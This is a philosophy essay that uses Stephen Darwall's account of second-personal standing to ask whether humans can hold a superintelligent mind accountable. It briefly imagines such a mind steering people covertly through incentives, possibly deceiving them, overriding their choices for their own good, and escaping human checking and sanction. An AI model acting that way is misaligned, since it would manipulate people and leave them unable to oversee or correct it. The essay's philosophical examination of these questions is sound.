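# Second-personal standing and holding a superior mind accountable

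## Respect, demands and what a superior mind could take away

Second-personal standing is the authority to make claims and demands on others and to hold them accountable for meeting them. Its best-known defender, the American moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, built his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* around the idea. It is called "second-personal" because whoever makes a demand speaks as an "I" to a "you". In an interview with the journal ethic@, Darwall counts requests, entreaties and reproaches as ways of taking up the same standpoint. Standing is a status, which is different from the power to get results. For example, a tenant whose landlord ignores her letters still has the authority to demand her deposit back.

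Darwall takes most of his examples from dealings between people, who can usually understand one another's excuses, check whether they are true, and penalize anyone who refuses to give one. People facing a mind far more capable than their own might not be able to do any of this. Whether they would still have standing to hold it accountable depends on what that standing consists of. The simplest place to start is Darwall's stock example, in which one person is standing on another's foot.

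### A foot, and two reasons to move it

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) compares two ways of giving a man who is standing on your foot a reason to get off.

You can show him that it hurts. If he has any sympathy, he will want your pain to stop and will see it as a bad state of affairs that there is reason to end. Philosophers call this reason agent-neutral because it applies to anyone who could relieve the pain. It applies to him because he is so well placed to do it. You don't have to say anything, since he might just notice you grimace, and he takes nothing on your authority.

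Or you can demand that he move. You might do this as the person whose foot it is, claiming a right against him, or on behalf of the moral community, whose members hold one another to a rule against treading on people, or both. Your demand gives him an agent-relative reason, one that concerns his own relations to you and to others. He can sensibly accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand, and if he accepts that, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls a reason that comes from a valid demand by someone with the authority to make it a second-personal reason.

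The foot goes free either way, so the difference can look academic. To show that it isn't, Darwall imagines a man who never treads on anyone. This man follows a rule of foot-avoidance scrupulously and gives it more weight than any other consideration, but he denies that anybody, even God, has the authority to demand that he follow it. Feet are perfectly safe around him. Yet in Darwall's view he does not respect people as persons, because he recognises no authority in them, and he cannot consistently think that anyone has a right to his care. He cannot even regard himself as morally obligated, since Darwall holds that a moral obligation is always something for which one answers to somebody. (Plenty of requirements are not like this. Reason requires people not to contradict themselves, but a stranger has no business demanding it of you unless the two of you are trying to work something out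 together.)

A superior mind could fit this model. It might follow rules that protect people better than any human law does, without being accountable to anyone for following them. People would then be safe, but if Darwall is right, the mind would not respect them.

### Two kinds of respect

Darwall wrote about respect long before he wrote about demands. His 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect" starts from a puzzle, which Lingle quotes at length in *Rethinking Respect*. Moralists say that all persons are entitled to respect. But people also think that a person can deserve respect or fail to deserve it, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

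His solution was to distinguish two attitudes that the word covers. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone for the quality of their character or conduct. It comes in degrees, and people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act within the limits that the fact sets. Everyone is due recognition respect as a person. A juror may have no appraisal respect for a defendant with a long record of cruelty and still give full weight to his right to a defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), philosophers widely regard this as the fundamental distinction in the subject, though some complain that it leaves no room for awe.

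A mind superior to humanity might find little to admire in human beings and so have little appraisal respect for them, but that would not settle whether it had to recognise them as persons. Appraisal respect in Darwall's sense depends on moral quality rather than cleverness, so the superior mind would not automatically deserve much of it either.

Lingle objects that Darwall never explains why both attitudes should count as *respect*. If they differ in kind, the word seems to have two unrelated meanings. She proposes that the esteeming kind, once philosophers describe it better, is basic and that recognition respect for persons derives from it. But she accepts that respecting a person's rights does not depend on the person's merits. Her objection is to Darwall's explanation, and it does not imply that a superior mind may disregard the rights of people it does not esteem.

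The 1977 account has a different gap, because it leaves open which fact about persons deserves weight. Recognition respect, as Darwall first defined it, can have almost anything as its object, including laws, other people's feelings and dangerous things. A sailor who takes the sea seriously respects it in this sense. Darwall later answered that the relevant fact about persons is their authority to make claims and demands. A reviewer of the 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that, on this view, dignity is that authority and respect is the proper recognition of it. Darwall has illustrated the change with the singer Aretha Franklin. Her song "Respect", with its call for her "propers", was the sort of thing he had in mind in the 1970s. To show what he now thinks an account of respect needs, he plays a diner scene from the film *The Blues Brothers*, in which her character makes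 her demands directly to the man concerned.

Respect in the later sense is also different from concern for a person's good. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines parents who press their visiting middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli, over her protests, because they judge that she would be better off eating it. When she was very young, they could properly have considered only her welfare. Now they are failing to respect her, and Darwall insists that this would be so even if they were right about the broccoli and had already counted the value to her of making her own choices. They overlook her authority to demand that they leave the decision to her. A superintelligence that ran human affairs for human benefit could make the same mistake on a very large scale, even if it were always right about what was good for people.

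Recognition can also depend on rank. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall says that he had earlier failed to separate recognition respect for persons from what he calls honour respect, by which people in an honour culture support or destroy one another's place in a hierarchy. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, thinks that the hierarchical notion is fundamental and that the egalitarian meaning was a decisive shift, brought about mainly by the Enlightenment and Kant in particular. If he is right about the history, equal respect is a fairly recent achievement among beings of roughly equal powers. That gives some reason not to take it for granted where powers are very unequal, though it does not show that equal respect would be inappropriate there.

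### Four concepts in a circle

Darwall defines the authority behind a demand through four concepts, each of which depends on the others. Applied to the foot example, they are as follows.

- *Practical authority.* You have practical authority over the man if, and only if, he has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and is responsible to you for complying. As far as your foot is concerned, you have it.
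- *Responsibility to someone.* He is responsible to you if, and only if, you have the authority to make some valid demand of him that gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
- *Valid demand.* Your demand is valid if it lies within your authority over him, so that he has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to you for doing so. "Get off my foot" passes. "Give me your coat as well" does not.
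- *Second-personal reason.* His reason to move is second-personal if it consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over him, and if he is accountable for complying.

Any explanation of one of these four ideas will be circular to someone who lacks the other three. The demand is valid because you have authority. You have authority because the person you address has a certain kind of reason to comply and answers to you for complying. The reason is of that kind because it comes from a valid demand.

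Darwall accepts the circle and thinks it shows that the concepts are irreducible. He concludes that premises containing none of these concepts cannot entail a conclusion that contains one. In particular, facts about how good it would be for someone to have authority do not establish that the person has it. Following the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, he calls such facts reasons of the wrong kind.

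It might be very good for humanity if a superintelligence answered to human beings, but that would not prove that they have the standing to hold it to account. Nor would excellent advice give the superintelligence authority over them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have if they treated its directives as binding. Darwall's counterexample, which Mark McBride discusses, is a financial expert. Darwall might do better if he treated her as entitled to give him orders about his money, but she still has no such entitlement. A superintelligence would be like that expert, but on every subject. Anyone who sides with Raz will find the example less decisive than Darwall does, but it at least shows that being right is a different idea from being in charge.

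A natural worry is that this account depends too much on people voicing their demands, since the man must keep off your foot even when you are asleep. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads Darwall as holding that some demands are "in force" from the standpoint of the moral community, whether or not anyone voices them. *Rights and the second-person standpoint*, a paper critical of Darwall, finds a kind of paradox here. Darwall claims that addressing a demand to someone gives that person a reason he would not otherwise have had, and also that every moral obligation is second-personal in this way. But if the duty to keep off your foot already held while you slept, it is not obvious what your demand adds when you wake up and make it. The idea of standing demands partly answers this problem, because it locates the reason in an authority that exists before anyone speaks, though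 it also makes the spoken demand matter less than the foot example first suggested.

### Competence and the reactive attitudes

A fallen branch or a baby can hurt someone's foot, but neither can receive a demand to get off it. They lack what Darwall calls second-personal competence, which is the ability to make demands, to recognise them as valid and to hold oneself to them.

Darwall illustrates the point by comparing demands with advice. You can be right to tell a man that he has good reason to take his medicine even if he could never understand why, and you can reasonably ask him to trust you. But to demand that he get off your foot, and hold him responsible if he doesn't, you have to assume that he can see the reason for himself, at least once you point it out, and can make the same demand of himself. Darwall also argues that anyone who makes a demand must credit the addressee with equal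 basic authority, a much more ambitious claim that needs its own examination.

By Darwall's test, a demand makes its addressee answerable only if the addressee can appreciate the reasons for it. A superior mind is unlikely to find a human demand too hard to understand. Human beings are the ones who would fail to understand, so the condition matters when the superior mind makes demands of them. If it requires something of people for reasons they could never appreciate, it may be giving them very good advice, but it has not made them answerable.

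People hold one another responsible mostly through feelings. Darwall borrows here from Strawson, whose essay "Freedom and Resentment" introduced the term "reactive attitudes". Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, explains that these attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show toward each other and themselves. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* discusses Strawson's example of having one's hand trodden on. It may hurt just as much if someone does it by accident while trying to help as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt causes a certain kind of resentment.

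Darwall adds that these attitudes contain an implicit demand. The victim feels resentment, which goes with an authority that only the victim has, including the authority to forgive. Anyone can feel indignation or moral blame, because anyone can speak for the moral community. In guilt, a person makes the same demand of themselves, and naturally expresses it by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. Admiration differs because a person can admire someone without addressing anything to them. Darwall finds the split between victim and community in the law. In the Marshall interview he cites the O. J. Simpson case, in which the people of California prosecuted Simpson for murder and the victims' families sued for damages. If a superior mind did wrong, the particular people it injured and humanity at large could likewise each have a claim against it.

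Some agents are exempt from being held accountable. In Paul Russell's account of Strawson, these include infants and the deranged. People drop the reactive attitudes toward them and adopt an "objective" one, seeing the individual as a matter for social policy and not as someone to reason with. Strawson had human limitations in mind, but humans and a superior mind could each take this attitude toward the other. People might come to treat the mind as they treat the weather, and it might manage them as a population.

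### Holding someone to account, step by step

Darwall describes the parts of holding someone to account separately, as he needs them. Putting them in order makes it easier to test the practice against a very unequal case. The six-step division below is this report's own.

1. A claimant has the authority to demand something of someone.
2. An addressee has an obligation to meet the demand, and the competence to recognise it.
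3. The claimant makes the demand and it gets uptake, which means that the addressee recognises it as a demand that calls for a response. A man who hears "get off my foot" merely as interesting evidence about your mood has not given it uptake.
4. The addressee answers. He may comply, explain himself, offer an excuse, admit fault or dispute the claim.
5. The claimant judges the answer, both for whether it is true and for whether it is good enough.
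6. The claimant responds, by accepting the excuse, forgiving, blaming, asking for compensation or imposing a sanction.

Suppose the man steps off and tells you that the bus lurched. You see that half the passengers have stumbled, accept his excuse as fair and let the matter drop. Nobody was penalized, but you still fully held him to account. Authority and obligation are matters of status, and the other four steps are things the two parties do.

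### Sanctioning, checking and following

A superintelligence is an agent whose abilities far exceed those of any human or human institution. Its advantage must be general, covering planning, persuasion and science as well as calculation, so a chess program that nobody can beat does not qualify. "Superior mind" is a broader term that covers superintelligences and any other agent with the same sort of advantage.

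People facing such an agent could lose three abilities on which they ordinarily rely, and each loss does its damage in a different way.

People might be unable to *sanction* a superior mind. A sanction is more than a threat, because it is a penalty that one party imposes on another to hold it responsible. Darwall compares a mere threat to a boxer's left jab, which an opponent respects without supposing that it has any authority. Losing the power to sanction removes only one of the possible responses at the end of the accountability process. People could still blame the mind, forgive it and accept its excuses. But the loss could also affect earlier stages, since an agent that had been answering only because it feared the consequences would no longer have a motive to answer.

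People might be unable to *check* what a superior mind says or does. To check is to establish whether a claim or an action is as described, whether or not one understands it. Being unable to check mainly affects how people judge the mind's answer to a complaint, because they have to take its word. It can also prevent them from complaining at all, since people who cannot find out what the mind has done will not know what to complain about.

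Claimants might also be unable to *follow* the answer, that is, to understand the reasons offered well enough to judge them for themselves. Like being unable to check the answer, this makes it harder to judge, but in a different way. Someone with a pocket calculator can check that two large primes multiply to give a certain number without knowing how anyone found them. It is also possible to follow an answer without being able to check it. A child could follow the excuse "I felt faint for a second", but you may have no way to check whether it is true. A claimant who can check an answer but not follow it may know that every statement in it is true and still be unable to say whether it is a justification. If they can follow it but not check it, they know that it would be a good justification if it were true.

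None of these losses directly removes the claimant's authority or the addressee's obligation, but they could still weaken both indirectly. Darwall ties authority to competence and to what the parties can reasonably accept from each other, and an extreme gap in ability might strain those conditions. It is therefore unclear whether human standing toward a superior mind can survive when people can no longer sanction it, check it or follow it. Any standing that did survive might still lose its content if the American philosopher Joel Feinberg was right that the activity of claiming gives rights their special moral significance.

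## Does making a demand presuppose equal authority?

Darwall's most ambitious claim about standing is that anyone who makes a demand thereby credits the recipient with authority equal to their own. If he is right, people would not have to persuade a superior mind to grant them standing, because the mind would have granted it the first time it demanded anything of them.

Darwall argues that making a demand presupposes equal authority, even though people give orders to subordinates every day. He tests the claim on a hard case, an army sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. Darwall accepts that the sergeant can give the private orders and he can't give her any, but argues that her rank depends on a more basic authority, which they have equally.

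### The sergeant and the private

Darwall does not number his steps, but his argument has roughly seven.

1. By giving the order, the sergeant offers the private a reason to do the push-ups that comes from her authority, and she holds him responsible for complying.
2. If she holds him responsible, she must think that he would be to blame if he disobeyed without an adequate excuse.
3. Blame appeals to a point of view that the person at fault can share. It tells him that he is to blame and that he should be able to see this for himself.
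4. So the sergeant must assume that the private can recognise her authority and can hold himself to the order because he recognises it.
5. To hold himself to the order, he has to make the same demand of himself, and that takes authority. She must therefore credit him with the authority to hold himself accountable.
6. His rank does not give him this authority. He has it as a free and rational agent who is able to make demands and recognise them, and the sergeant has it for the same reason.
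7. So by giving the order, the sergeant presupposes that she and the private share a basic authority, as persons, to make claims and demands of each other.

People can presuppose something without thinking about it. A shopkeeper who takes your money, for example, presupposes that it is yours to spend. A sergeant might sincerely believe that privates are worthless, but if Darwall is right, what her orders presuppose would conflict with that belief.

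Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, describes the sergeant as commanding a person who happens to be a soldier under her command. As fellow persons, they can both see that his being under her command is a reason for him to obey. This also limits what she can order, since he has to be able to accept the order without giving up his dignity.

Darwall then imagines that the private scowls and the sergeant, suspecting that he is about to disobey, reminds him that she can put him in detention. Another soldier who happened to have the keys to the cells could make the same threat, but the sergeant has to think that hers is different. In terms that Darwall borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, her order *obligates* the private, while the other soldier could only *oblige* him, as a gunman obliges people to hand over their wallets. She must also accept that threatening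 him with detention without the authority to do so would violate his standing. His rank can't explain that standing, because it only places him below her.

Step 4 comes from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist. He is an unlikely ally for Darwall, because he thought that morality came into the world when God imposed his will on it. In *Pufendorf on Morality, Sociability, and Moral Powers* (2012), Darwall asks how God could do this. On Pufendorf's view, people recognise God's authority to direct them and to make them answer, rather than simply deferring to him as elephant seals defer to a dominant male. Someone under an obligation fears harm, as a coerced person does, but also accepts that the harm would be just if they disobeyed. Darwall concludes that nobody can be accountable to another person, or even God, unless they can hold themselves accountable.

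The other source is the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wrote in the 1790s about what happens when one free agent summons another to act. If someone pushes you through a door, they have moved you without addressing you at all. If they tell you to go through it, they are trying to direct you, but only by way of your own free choice. Darwall takes from Fichte the thought that anyone who addresses a demand to you must treat you as free and rational in the same sense in which they are. (Hegel's more famous argument about recognition deals with a different matter, which is what recognition is worth when it comes from a subordinate.)

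### What people would gain

If the argument works, basic authority depends on reaching a threshold of second-personal competence, and competence beyond that threshold adds none. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, compared this sort of property to being inside a circle, where all the points are equally inside even though some are closer to the centre. A private with a law degree has no more basic authority than one who left school at sixteen, and a superintelligence would have no more than either.

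This depends on rejecting Joseph Raz's account of authority, because if authority rests on helping people act better on their own reasons, it can grow with ability. In Raz's example, a sergeant orders a private to commandeer a van. Raz thinks the order gives the private a reason that excludes other reasons, so the private no longer weighs them himself (Stern 2014, *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*). A mind with better judgement than anyone else on every subject might therefore have authority over almost everything people do. Darwall uses the case of the financial expert to try to block this conclusion, but McBride notes that Raz has replied to it, so Darwall can't take the point for granted.

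Suppose, though, that Darwall is right, and that a superintelligence orders a government to close its coal plants and says it will hold the ministers responsible if they refuse. It would then be crediting the ministers with the same basic authority it claims for itself. Likewise, people who demand that the superintelligence answer for something it has done commit themselves to thinking that it can make demands of them.

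Darwall's argument might allow people to accuse a superior mind of being inconsistent, but it could not make the mind care. A mind that did care could become consistent by no longer making demands, which would not help them. Slave owners, for example, constantly gave orders while denying that their slaves had any standing. Korsgaard reports that Darwall does not accuse them of a conceptual confusion. She thinks he should go further, because there is something especially perverse about giving commands to slaves. The owner relies on the slave's ability to understand and respond to reasons while treating the slave as an object. But even if she is right, slavery lasted for a very long time despite the contradiction.

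### Authority over whom?

The weakest point in the argument is the phrase "of each other" in the last step. The sergeant has to accept that the private has authority over himself. Both then have authority over the private, but nothing so far has shown that anyone except the sergeant has authority over the sergeant. Similarly, if a lodger and her landlord both have keys to the lodger's room, it doesn't follow that the lodger can get into the landlord's room.

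Gary Watson raised a doubt of this kind in a 2007 symposium on Darwall's book in the journal *Ethics*. Darwall (2007) replied to him and the other two critics, Korsgaard and R. Jay Wallace, in *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson*. His best answer to the objection is the idea, found throughout his work, that people who blame themselves do so as members of the moral community. If the private feels guilty about skipping his push-ups, he is judging himself from a point of view that anyone could take up. He is then using an authority over persons in general, including the sergeant.

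This helps only if the shared point of view is already one of equals. An army has a shared point of view too, since everyone in a platoon can judge himself by the same regulations. But under those regulations, privates might never be allowed to judge sergeants. A private could then see his own faults from the army's point of view and still have no authority over the sergeant.

Korsgaard imagines a commander and a soldier who both believe that rank is itself a reason for inferiors to submit to superiors. The soldier obeys because he accepts this reason, and he would hold himself accountable if he disobeyed. He seems to have everything the first five steps require, yet neither man believes in any authority except rank.

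Darwall can't easily object that the soldier isn't really determining himself freely. Elsewhere in the book he argues against Kant that an agent can be free, in the sense that reasoning requires, while acting on a principle that has nothing to do with equal dignity, as long as the agent adopts the principle as its own. Korsgaard asks why the soldier's freedom can't be of the same sort. Darwall might also object that a good state of affairs never entitles anyone to make a demand. Korsgaard anticipates this and points out that these two men believe that rank warrants commands and accountability.

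Her example works just as well with intelligence in place of rank. Humans might come to believe that lesser minds ought to obey greater ones, and a superior mind might agree. People would then obey it sincerely and feel guilty when they failed. Both sides might be wrong, but it would be hard to show this just by pointing out that one was giving orders to the other.

Robert Stern develops the objection most fully in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands* (2014). He accepts that if the private regards the sergeant's authority as legitimate, the private must think himself blameworthy for disobeying her. But Stern distinguishes between blaming someone and making a law for them. When the sergeant orders twenty push-ups every morning, she gives her platoon a new reason to do them. Blame creates no new reason, because it is a response to someone's failure to act on reasons they already had. Stern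 quotes a passage in which Darwall says much the same. So everyone in the platoon can blame the private for disobeying, even though only the sergeant can give the order.

Stern's distinction causes more trouble for Darwall than for people who want to hold a superior mind accountable. Darwall wants to show that human beings can impose moral obligations on one another without God's help, which requires something like the power to make laws. Holding a superior mind accountable would require only the authority to demand that it meet obligations it already has. A private, for example, can complain if his sergeant steals his boots, even though he can't order her to do push-ups.

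Stern replies, in the case of God, that a believer could accept that people hold one another to moral demands and still say that they are only demanding obedience to God's law. Any apology or explanation would then be owed to God and not to them. This reply relies on God being the source of the law. A superintelligence would not become the source of morality by being more intelligent than everyone else, and if it is subject to the same moral law as human beings, Stern's argument does not exempt it from their complaints.

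Darwall can still appeal to the example of the threat. If the sergeant would violate the private's standing by threatening him without authority, he would seem to have a complaint against her, not just authority over himself. Stern considers a similar argument. Nobody worries about whether they are exercising legitimate authority over a desk, so the fact that we worry about this with people suggests that people have some moral status that even God would have to respect. Stern agrees that they have a status but denies that it has to include the authority to make demands. Coercion can harm or belittle people, and that might be reason enough not to coerce them.

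So the private's complaint needs an extra premise that if someone violates your standing, you can call them to account. Most people would find this hard to give up, but it is a moral premise, and an order to do ten push-ups does not presuppose it.

### Authority from above

Some religious philosophers disagree with Darwall and think that obligation requires a superior. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that moral obligation makes sense only if there is a divine lawgiver. She thought that legislation required superior power, and she ridiculed the Kantian idea that people make laws for themselves, comparing it to calling each decision a vote that always comes out 1–0. Stern finds an older version in the seventeenth-century jurist John Selden, who added that "an equal cannot bind me: we may untie one another". If Selden is right, a community of equals could never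 have created binding obligations.

Darwall replies that the religious view is unstable because it can't explain why God's authority is legitimate. If God is merely powerful, people have a prudential reason to obey but no obligation. If it is right to obey him, then something was right before he commanded anything. Leibniz raised this difficulty against Pufendorf, and philosophers now call it Pufendorf's circle. Pufendorf tried to answer it by appealing to gratitude, since people owe God their existence. Darwall asks why other obligations can't also exist without a command if an obligation of gratitude can.

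Darwall responds that God's authority is legitimate because people can hold themselves responsible for obeying him. But Stern points out that a person can also blame himself out of neurosis. To tell whether his self-blame is legitimate, we need to know whether he did anything wrong, and if he did, the wrongness explains what the self-blame was supposed to explain. Stern thinks believers can do better by following the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez, who held that some acts are right before God commands them and that the command makes them obligatory. Accepting this view means giving up Pufendorf's extreme position, but it gives believers no reason to treat human beings as God's equals.

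More recent defenders of unequal authority appeal to what God does for human beings, or to how they are related to him. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, "Summary" (Final Chapter)*, the philosopher John Hare holds that God has objective authority over all human beings, whether they recognise it or not, because his role as sovereign gives them rightful reason to comply. Hare also holds that God sustains even their power to accept or reject a command. In *God and Moral Obligation* (2013), C. Stephen Evans compares obligations to God with those that come with social relationships, such as the one between a child and its parents, and he counts the relation of creature to creator as a relationship of this sort. Whether God owes creatures anything in return is a separate dispute.

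The theists may well show that authority can be unequal, and if any of their positions is coherent, someone can make a demand without presupposing an equal. But they don't show that intelligence confers authority, and a superior mind would find it difficult to use their arguments. Suárez's case for God's authority rests partly on knowledge and power, which a superintelligence might have, but also on perfect goodness, which nobody could infer from its abilities. Hare's God sustains people's power to choose, which a superintelligence would not do. And if making someone gives you authority over them, as Evans's comparison suggests, a superintelligence built by human beings could not claim authority over its makers on that basis.

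### A mind that never makes demands

Darwall's argument begins with a demand, so it does not apply when a superior mind gets people to do what it wants without making one. Suppose such a mind wants the people of a river valley to leave before it floods. It could order them out and hold them responsible if they stayed. But it could also raise the price of insurance, move the bus routes and arrange for good jobs on higher ground. After ten years the valley would be empty, and nobody would have received a demand.

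Darwall describes an agent who could live like this. Korsgaard explains that his "naive practical reasoner" treats desires as a way of perceiving what is valuable and then acts to bring valuable states of affairs about. It acts for reasons, but none of them comes from anyone's authority. Darwall thinks this agent has an incomplete picture of the reasons there are but is perfectly intelligible. He needs the agent to be intelligible because he uses it to argue that Kant was wrong to derive morality from the bare idea of acting for reasons.

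Korsgaard objects that the second-person standpoint then looks optional. Darwall replies in part that people find it very difficult to avoid, noting that even Stalin resented people and made up justifications for what he did. This is good evidence about human beings, since few people have been in a better position to do without justifications, but it is poor evidence about a mind with a different psychology. Darwall also admits that avoiding the standpoint would not be incoherent.

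He also argues that an agent who never took up the standpoint would miss reasons that exist anyway. On his view, nobody can give people equal dignity or take it away by disrespecting them. So the people of the valley would keep their standing even if the mind never noticed it. Korsgaard worries that the mind might never have a reason to look. If people have standing toward an agent that makes no demands, something other than its demands must explain why.

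Korsgaard has an alternative that does not depend on demands between people. She argues that any agent able to reflect on its own impulses has to decide whether to act on them, and that by deciding, it gives itself a law. If Kant is right that an unconditional law must be one that the agent could will for everybody, then a mind that acts on such laws can't opt out of morality, however little it has to do with other people. But Korsgaard concedes that this only establishes an obligation to itself to treat others in certain ways. To show that it owes this treatment *to them*, she thinks we need Darwall's second-personal reasons. Rather like the man who scrupulously avoids treading on feet, a superior mind convinced by Kant would answer to itself, but not yet to people, for how it treats them.

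In a footnote, Korsgaard says she is tempted to think that people commit themselves to one another's equal authority whenever they talk and expect to be understood, because talking is a kind of command to think certain thoughts. If so, a superior mind could avoid conceding human standing only by never speaking to anybody, or by speaking to people as they chatter to their pets. This seems too strong. Someone who announces that the next train leaves at noon expects passengers to understand him, but he isn't holding them responsible for anything. Similarly, a superior mind could tell people in a valley many true things about floods without claiming any authority over them.

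Wallace's contribution to the symposium is more promising. According to Stern's review, Wallace argued that one person can wrong another without flouting any demand. If so, the mind might have wronged the people of the valley, for example by deceiving them about the insurance, even though neither side ever demanded anything. Darwall later replied that Wallace also gives victims a privileged basis for complaint. Such a complaint involves blame, and blame implies the authority to demand better treatment. The disagreement hardly matters for the people of the valley. If the mind wronged them, they have grounds to complain, and on Darwall's view they can also demand that it answer. But neither philosopher can derive the obligation itself from the example, because the mind has to owe the people something before it can wrong them.

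Stern also describes Darwall's attempt to derive a particular obligation from the practice of making demands. On this argument, demands are possible only if people can hold themselves responsible, so there must be an obligation not to take that ability away, though other considerations could outweigh it. Such an obligation would count against a mind that managed people so thoroughly that they no longer made any decisions worth answering for. But the obligation again comes from a practice of making demands, and the naive practical reasoner would want to know why it should join that practice.

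### Could greater abilities bring a higher status?

Human beings have drawn Darwall's threshold in a convenient place, just low enough to include themselves. One might suspect that there is another threshold further up. Philosophers often say that human beings have "full moral status", and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, compares this to a fuel gauge on which humans are already at the top. He asks whether some future being could matter more than a human does, as most people think that a human matters more than a frog. (Schwitzgebel uses "moral standing" for how much a being matters for its own sake. To avoid confusion with the authority to make demands, it is clearer to call this moral status.)

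He describes three ways this might happen. The simplest is for a being to have much more of whatever gives humans their status. If that is the capacity for pleasure and pain, the being might feel far greater pleasures. It might also be far more rational or more able to flourish, if status depends on one of those. But people don't usually reason like this about one another. They don't think that a moody person who feels everything intensely deserves more consideration than a placid one, or that the more rational of two sisters matters more. This suggests that a certain level is enough, and that everyone above it has equal status.

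Schwitzgebel sees two ways around the threshold. A being might have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference became one of kind. Or it might have the same formal status as a human but deserve more weight in practice. Utilitarians similarly count a mouse's suffering equally with the same amount of human suffering, but usually give humans priority because they think humans have richer experiences.

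Philosophers had a similar dispute about human enhancement, over whether drugs or genetic changes might produce "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary people. Jeff McMahan took the possibility seriously in 2009. If human beings have a higher status than animals because of their mental capacities, it is hard to explain why another large increase in those capacities should make no difference. Allen Buchanan argued the same year that personhood is a threshold, so enhanced people would be better at many things without being more than persons. Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that Buchanan's response fails, but he did not conclude that enhancement must be objectionable. He suggested that even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, that immunity might not be distributed any worse across all beings.

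McMahan's question is a good one, and a defender of the threshold has to answer it by explaining why the line falls where it does. Darwall has an explanation, but only for authority. He places the line at the abilities someone needs to receive a demand and answer for it. If a person already has those abilities, it is difficult to see what greater intelligence would add to their authority to complain when somebody treads on their foot. It is much less clear that the same line should settle how much a being's pleasures count, or whose life to save in an emergency.

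Much of the worry about superior beings confuses how much someone's interests count with how much authority they have over others. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and gives it to the patient who would lose most without it. Her interests have counted for more than the other patients', but she has no authority over them. If she takes another patient's coat, he can still demand it back. A judge does have authority over the people in her courtroom, but if the building caught fire, her life would be worth no more than theirs. Similarly, babies lack second-personal competence, yet their suffering matters as much as anyone's.

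A being with immense pleasures might therefore have interests that outweigh those of a whole city, and Darwall's argument does not rule this out. If so, the being might even be justified in doing things to people that no human being could justify. But a justification is something one party offers another, and those people could still be entitled to ask for it.

Schwitzgebel's other two routes are stranger. A superior mind might have some capacity, which he calls Z, that humans can't conceive of. Sea turtles will never understand cryptocurrency, and humans may have similar limits. If moral status comes from several capacities, there is no clear reason to think humans have all of them. He admits he can only describe the possibility in the abstract, but he isn't sure it is impossible in principle.

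On Darwall's view, Z could not give a superior mind authority over human beings, even if it gave that mind interests that mattered more. People are answerable only for demands whose authority they can recognise, and they could not recognise an authority based on something they cannot conceive of. Minds that had Z might still have kinds of authority over one another that humans would know nothing about. Someone who rejects Darwall's condition, as Hare does in the case of God, can still say that Z gives its owner authority whether or not people recognise it. But they would have to explain why it does, and by hypothesis no human being could give that explanation.

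The remaining route to higher standing is through numbers. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and merge again later. It may deserve the same consideration as one person, or as a hundred, or there may be no definite answer. If each copy could make and recognise demands while it existed, it would presumably have standing during that time. Human beings would then have many more claimants to deal with, which would soon cause problems for any system of one vote each. But a hundred people who each have standing do not add up to somebody with a higher standing, and you could still ask each copy by what right it made its demand.

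A superior mind could still decide that the threshold for authority lies above human beings, just as human beings place it above dogs. But it could not then consistently hold people responsible for obeying it, since that would treat them as competent to answer. Dog trainers give commands, hand out treats and scold, but few think a dog owes them an explanation. A mind that placed people below the threshold would have to treat them the same way and stop blaming them when they disobeyed.

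## Can a superior mind owe humans anything?

The foot-avoider, who never treads on anyone but denies that anyone may demand this of him, could be very conscientious. Darwall grants that he could treat his rule as excluding other reasons, much as Raz thinks a sergeant's order does. If he is late for a train, he gives his hurry no weight in deciding whether to step on your foot.

He may still owe you something even though he would deny it. John Stuart Mill, whom Darwall follows here, wrote that others may exact a duty from a person "as one exacts a debt". What the man owes depends on whether he can recognise your authority, and he seems able to. He understands rules, controls his feet, and could see the force of your complaint if he allowed himself to. Someone who could never see it would be in a different position, because Darwall, like Pufendorf, holds that a demand is valid only if the person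 who receives it can come to accept it and hold himself to it.

Human standing toward a superior mind depends partly on whether the mind can recognise human demands. If it can but refuses to, it still owes people whatever they validly demand. If it can't, people may have no more of a claim against it than against an avalanche.

### What perfect treatment leaves out

A superintelligence like the foot-avoider might run people's hospitals and power stations and never injure, deceive or rob anyone. No one would have an obvious complaint against it.

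Darwall borrows a distinction from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. Favours naturally produce gratitude and injuries produce resentment. Ordinary just treatment falls between them, and people are entitled to expect it and don't have to be grateful for it. If the superintelligence owes people nothing, there is no such middle ground, and everything good it does for them is a favour. Even not poisoning a city's water would be a favour, which the inhabitants might be grateful for but wouldn't be entitled to expect.

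People can also waive their rights. A father teaching his small daughter to waltz can tell her to stand on his feet. The foot-avoider doesn't recognize this kind of permission. He could follow a rule with an exception for people who are willing, but he would treat your willingness as one more fact about your foot, like the thickness of your shoe. Similarly, if a patient refused treatment, the superintelligence might stop only because it had calculated that people do better when doctors respect their refusals. It would have done what she asked without accepting that the decision was hers.

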